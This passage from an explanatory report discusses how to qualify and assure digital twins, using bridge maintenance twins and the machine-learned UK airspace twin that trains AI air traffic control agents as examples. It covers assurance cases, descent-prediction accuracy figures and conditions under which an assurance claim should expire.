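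DNV's practice may also be too general for twins that guide maintenance, as most bridge twins would. *Digital twin qualification for maintenance*, which describes a doctoral project at NTNU, the Norwegian university where Björklund and Lundteigen worked, calls for a specialised method. One reason is that users cannot see the algorithms that diagnose faults and predict failures, so they struggle to judge whether to trust them.

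### When the parameter value is the safety claim

A bridge owner usually wants to know how strong one particular bridge is now. The parameters fitted to that bridge determine the answer, and tests on a range of simulated bridges cannot show that those values are right.

Suppose an uncorroded girder can safely carry a 60-tonne lorry, and its capacity falls in proportion to the steel it loses. Engineers believe that between 70 and 100 per cent of the steel remains, so the capacity is between 42 and 60 tonnes and they can approve a 40-tonne lorry. No update within that range would change their decision, and the battery's software is protected in the same way.

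A 48-tonne lorry can cross safely only if the girder retains at least 80 per cent of its steel. The twin's estimate is 78 per cent, so the engineers refuse it permission to cross. A recalibration then raises the estimate to 84 per cent, which gives a capacity of about 50 tonnes, so they allow the lorry to cross. The table would class this recalibration as a parameter update that needs no new assurance. But if frost or a drifting strain gauge caused the rise, the lorry will cross a girder that is too weak for it.

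For a bridge, then, if a decision depends on the new value, the owner needs evidence from outside the data used to fit it, such as an ultrasonic measurement of the steel's thickness. A load test can check the girder's stiffness, but it doesn't measure its strength directly. Restricting traffic causes some detours, but an owner can do it as soon as an estimate falls and investigate afterwards. The owner should wait for the evidence before allowing heavier lorries.

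The table is even harder to apply to a neural-network twin. Björklund and colleagues call for physics-based models with clearly defined relationships between the parameters. A network's weights have no physical range to check against the range tested, and retraining can change its predictions even for conditions that the new data don't include. Retraining is therefore more like replacing the model than updating a resistance value, and the owner should repeat the qualification tests each time.

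Markussen and colleagues point out that regression testing is difficult when an AI system can give different results for the same input. The owner would then have to run each test several times and decide in advance how much variation to accept. For a bridge, the tests should include recordings from hard frosts and past load tests, because a network retrained on a mild year may have become less accurate in frost and under test loads, and the new data would not show this.

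## The UK airspace twin: a written case that a learned twin is accurate enough

Before deciding which tests to repeat after an update, an owner has to know what each earlier test showed. An assurance case records this in a written argument, with evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, January 2026) outlines one for a digital twin of UK airspace.

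Like a bridge, airspace is critical infrastructure, and its routes, traffic and aircraft change over the years. *Easyjet and British Airways criticise air traffic control operator on fresh flight chaos* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that the two airlines questioned the resilience of the UK's air traffic control when delays hit British airports again in September. Part of the twin is machine-learned, so its developers have to justify relying on predictions learned from past data, as a bridge owner would.

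### What the twin simulates and what it learned

The twin comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The partners built it to train and test AI agents that issue instructions to aircraft as a human controller does. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* that it covers the 32 sectors run from the London Area Control Centre and can replay traffic from more than 20 million flights since 2016.

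When an agent takes over a sector, replay is no longer enough, because the recording contains only what the aircraft did under a human controller. The twin has to predict how they would respond to the agent's instructions. It starts from BADA, the industry's standard model of aircraft performance, in which

rate of climb = (thrust − drag) × airspeed ÷ (mass × gravity) × energy share

The energy share is the part of the energy that changes the aircraft's height and not its speed. A negative rate is a descent. BADA gives a single prediction for each aircraft type, whereas real flights vary. For descents, the team therefore replaced BADA's drag and airspeed with learned curves. The drag at height h is

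D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

where μ is the average curve, the φs are typical ways in which flights depart from it, and the αs are weights that differ from flight to flight. Drawing random weights produces a new, plausible descent.

In *Probabilistic Simulation of Aircraft Descent via a Hybrid Physics-Data Approach*, Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas (2025) fitted these curves to 116,066 descents. Radar doesn't measure drag, so they calculated it from each aircraft's speed and rate of descent, using BADA's standard mass for the type. The learned drag therefore also absorbs differences in weight, much as the correction factors at Worms absorbed missing physics.

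In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on an adapted version of the basic course that NATS gives its trainee controllers. Between trials in January and August 2025, one agent improved from "unsatisfactory" in all four competencies to "satisfactory" in three. This result is of little use unless the simulated aircraft fly like real ones.

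### From the top claim down to the evidence

Keane and colleagues begin with a goal claim, that the twin "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". Accuracy is how closely the twin's output matches measured data, and fidelity is how realistically and completely it represents the airspace. Statements of context then limit the claim by defining the intended use as training and testing AI agents and by excluding military and police flights.

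Four arguments support the goal claim, and each rests on more specific property claims, 11 in all:

| Argument about | Property claims |
|---|---|
| The data | The data are relevant and complete; they are valid and free of serious errors |
| The virtual airspace | It represents real data; it replays flights accurately; it generates realistic artificial scenarios |
| The trajectory predictor | It matches the training college's simulator; its average predictions match real flights; its uncertainty is realistic |
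| The AI agents | The connection to the twin preserves information; the agents can meet performance standards; they can explain their plans |

The team checks the data against the real world, the replay against the data, and the predictions against the replay. An engineer can therefore tell whether an error began in the data, the replay or the predictor. But each check relies on the previous stage being correct, so predictions can match the replay perfectly even if the radar data behind it are wrong.

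The team divides each property claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test. The test results are the evidence, and the team records its assumptions and the reasons for them alongside the results. For example, language models write some of the artificial scenarios, and the team requires each model to pass every benchmark for following instructions. GPT-5 passed them all after feedback on its mistakes. A different language model would need its own claim and tests.

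### One branch: descending Boeing 737-800s

The branch that Keane and colleagues follow furthest concerns the Boeing 737-800, the most common aircraft in this airspace, during descent, the hardest phase to predict. It runs from the goal claim through the argument about the trajectory predictor to the claim that the predictor's uncertainty is realistic. For this aircraft, that requires simulated descents to vary in the same way as real ones. The evidence compares the two sets of flights:

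| Quantity | KS distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed, upper part of descent | 0.159 | 2.73 knots |
| Airspeed, lower part | 0.149 | 4.49 knots |
| Rate of descent, upper part | 0.145 | 180 feet per minute |
| Rate of descent, lower part | 0.149 | 187 feet per minute |
| Time to bottom of descent | 0.158 | 31.8 seconds |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For descent time, the largest gap between the shares of real and simulated flights that have finished descending by a given time is 15.8 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance is the average shift needed to turn one distribution into the other, here about 32 seconds.

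Keane and colleagues set no pass mark for these distances. They judge whether the distributions look similar and whether the model improves on its earlier versions. Their evidence therefore measures the difference between simulated and real flights but cannot establish that it is small enough. Hodgkin and colleagues found that a more complex model reduced the KS distance for airspeed at one height from 0.15 to 0.08. The twin uses the simpler model, and the case does not show whether the larger distance matters. Some real 737s descend unusually slowly at first, which none of the models reproduced, so an agent trained on the twin would rarely encounter such an aircraft.

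The neighbouring claim, about average predictions, does have a minimum standard, which is to outperform BADA. On average descents the learned models do so easily. Across 13 aircraft types, BADA's error in the mean descent time was 166 seconds, against 16 to 23 for the learned models. Individual flights are harder to predict. Pepper and colleagues simulated a week of real traffic and compared each descending 737-800 with its recorded flight:

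| Average error | Twin | BADA |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 16.8 knots | 23.0 knots |
| Rate of descent | 566 feet per minute | 1,009 feet per minute |

The twin clearly outperforms the industry standard, but that doesn't establish that it is accurate enough to test a controller. If an error of 566 feet per minute lasted for one minute, the simulated aircraft would be 566 feet too high or too low, which is more than half the usual vertical separation of 1,000 feet.

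The test week began on 1 July 2019, within the July to September period covered by the predictor's training data. The test therefore resembles checking the Nibelungen twin against June, when all three of its models appeared accurate. Keane and colleagues also plan to check the coverage of the twin's 95 per cent intervals, but neither paper reports a result.

The most convincing accuracy limits come from instructors at the NATS training college, who advised that errors below 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, half the separation standards, would hardly affect the conflicts in an exercise. The twin's average errors were well below both limits in all 31 exercises. However, an average over all aircraft and times can hide a large error in one aircraft's position. Keane and colleagues propose checking the largest error on each flight, which would be a better test.

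### Gaps, changes and missing rules

Keane and colleagues say they do not yet claim the twin is assured. They present the case as an outline of the evidence still needed. All of them work for the Turing Institute or NATS, so no outside reviewer has tested the argument yet.

They and Pepper and colleagues list several gaps. The twin cannot simulate holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly at or above a certain speed as one to fly at exactly that speed. It also simplifies the busy lower airspace around London. The case covers accuracy and fidelity but not safety, which would require stricter limits and a search for ways the system could fail. The case also treats the twin separately from the agents, although the two together might behave in ways that neither does alone.

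When the twin replays a past date, it loads the sector boundaries that applied then, but its learned curves still describe the summer of 2019, regardless of later changes in airlines' procedures or the weather. For *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data*, a later study of climbs, Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas (2026) drew five random days from every month of a year to limit seasonal bias. They also gave the model the wind, temperature, airline and route, which improved its predictions by about 20 per cent.

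Live data would keep the twin more current but make it harder to assure. Aerospace America describes plans for an experiment in 2026 that would feed an agent real-time information about aircraft. *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace* (Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti, 2026) proposes using radar readings to refine each prediction with a particle filter, the method that Ward and colleagues used in the London tunnels. Keane and colleagues point out that validating such a twin while it runs always lags, because it measures how accurate the twin was a moment ago. Projecting that accuracy forward needs another method, which also needs assurance. They add that European and American regulators consider learning in real time incompatible with current certification processes.

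Pepper and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for assuring digital twins in air traffic management, and no detailed published standards for machine-learned models there. Regulators are working on rules for AI across aviation. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply its general AI framework to particular areas of aviation. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) still listed the latest issue of its AI guidance as "proposed". The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) intends to publish initial guidance early in 2027.

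NATS (2026) announced that it had used a platform based on the twin in autumn 2025 to assess applicants for controller training. Some of the evidence from the training exercises probably applies to recruitment too. But recruitment is outside the intended use in the published case, and a new use needs its own claim even if the twin has not changed.

### A claim about a bridge, with expiry conditions

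A bridge owner could use the same structure. The following sketch is an illustration, with invented limits, for a twin that helps to schedule inspections:

| Part of the case | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Goal claim | The twin is accurate enough to schedule inspections |
| Context | Traffic up to 44 tonnes; no use for clearing heavier loads |
| Property claim | Nine in ten predictions of strain at the middle of girder 3 are within 10 microstrain of the reading |
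| Evidence | A year of readings not used in calibration, including a winter, and a load test |
| Assumption | The strain gauge reads correctly |
| Justification | Engineers checked that errors of 10 microstrain would not change an inspection date |

The claim is specific to one girder because a twin can be accurate in one place and wrong in another, as at Worms. Keane and colleagues similarly divide their claims by aircraft type and phase of flight.

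The owner should also write down when the claim stops being valid. The triggers for re-qualification in the battery study concern changes to the twin or the equipment, but a claim can also expire because the weather, a sensor or the age of the data has taken it beyond its evidence:

| Expiry condition (illustrative) | How the owner finds out | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening, new bearings or resurfacing | Maintenance log | Claim ends when work starts |
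| Concrete below −8 °C or above 34 °C, the limits of the calibration data | Thermometers in the concrete | Claim pauses until the temperature is back in range |
| Gauge silent for a week, replaced, or in conflict with its neighbour | Data logger and maintenance log | Claim pauses until engineers have checked the gauge |
| Fewer than 82 of the last 100 predictions within 10 microstrain | Monthly calculation | Claim ends until engineers find the cause and test again |
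| Three years since the calibration data | Calendar | Claim ends |

The limit of 82 allows for chance. If the true rate is 90 per cent and the 100 readings are independent, fewer than 82 will be within the tolerance about once in 200 checks. A single check will detect a fall to 72 per cent about 98 per cent of the time, but a fall to 85 per cent only about one time in six. Readings taken minutes apart are not independent, so the engineers should spread the 100 over many days.

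If the gauge on girder 3 stops working, an engineer can use the links between claims and evidence to find and suspend every claim that relies on it, while claims about other girders remain valid.

### If nobody revises the case

An owner may file the assurance case when the twin is approved, and nobody may open it again. Bridge owners have reason to take this objection seriously, because those in Ye and colleagues' study tended to keep approval documents but not the structural models, so a case could easily outlast the twin it describes.

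One reply, which Keane and colleagues propose for live use of the airspace twin, is to tie the claims to limits that software monitors. The software would warn the agents to stop trusting the predictions when incoming data fall outside the conditions the case covers, and an agent might then hand back control. It would also warn them when data arrive too late. On a bridge, the system that records the temperature could mark the twin's forecasts as unsupported during a hard frost that the case doesn't cover, without anyone having to reread the case.

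Monitoring can fail too, as it did at the Saint Anthony Falls Bridge when a programming error stopped a warning email. The claim should therefore lapse if the monthly check doesn't run or nobody renews the claim by its expiry date, and the owner may then no longer use the twin for that purpose. Raising a limit to silence an alarm should require the same review as changing the claim.

Monitoring also misses damage that hardly changes the readings, such as early corrosion inside concrete, so a claim about strength needs to expire at the next physical inspection.
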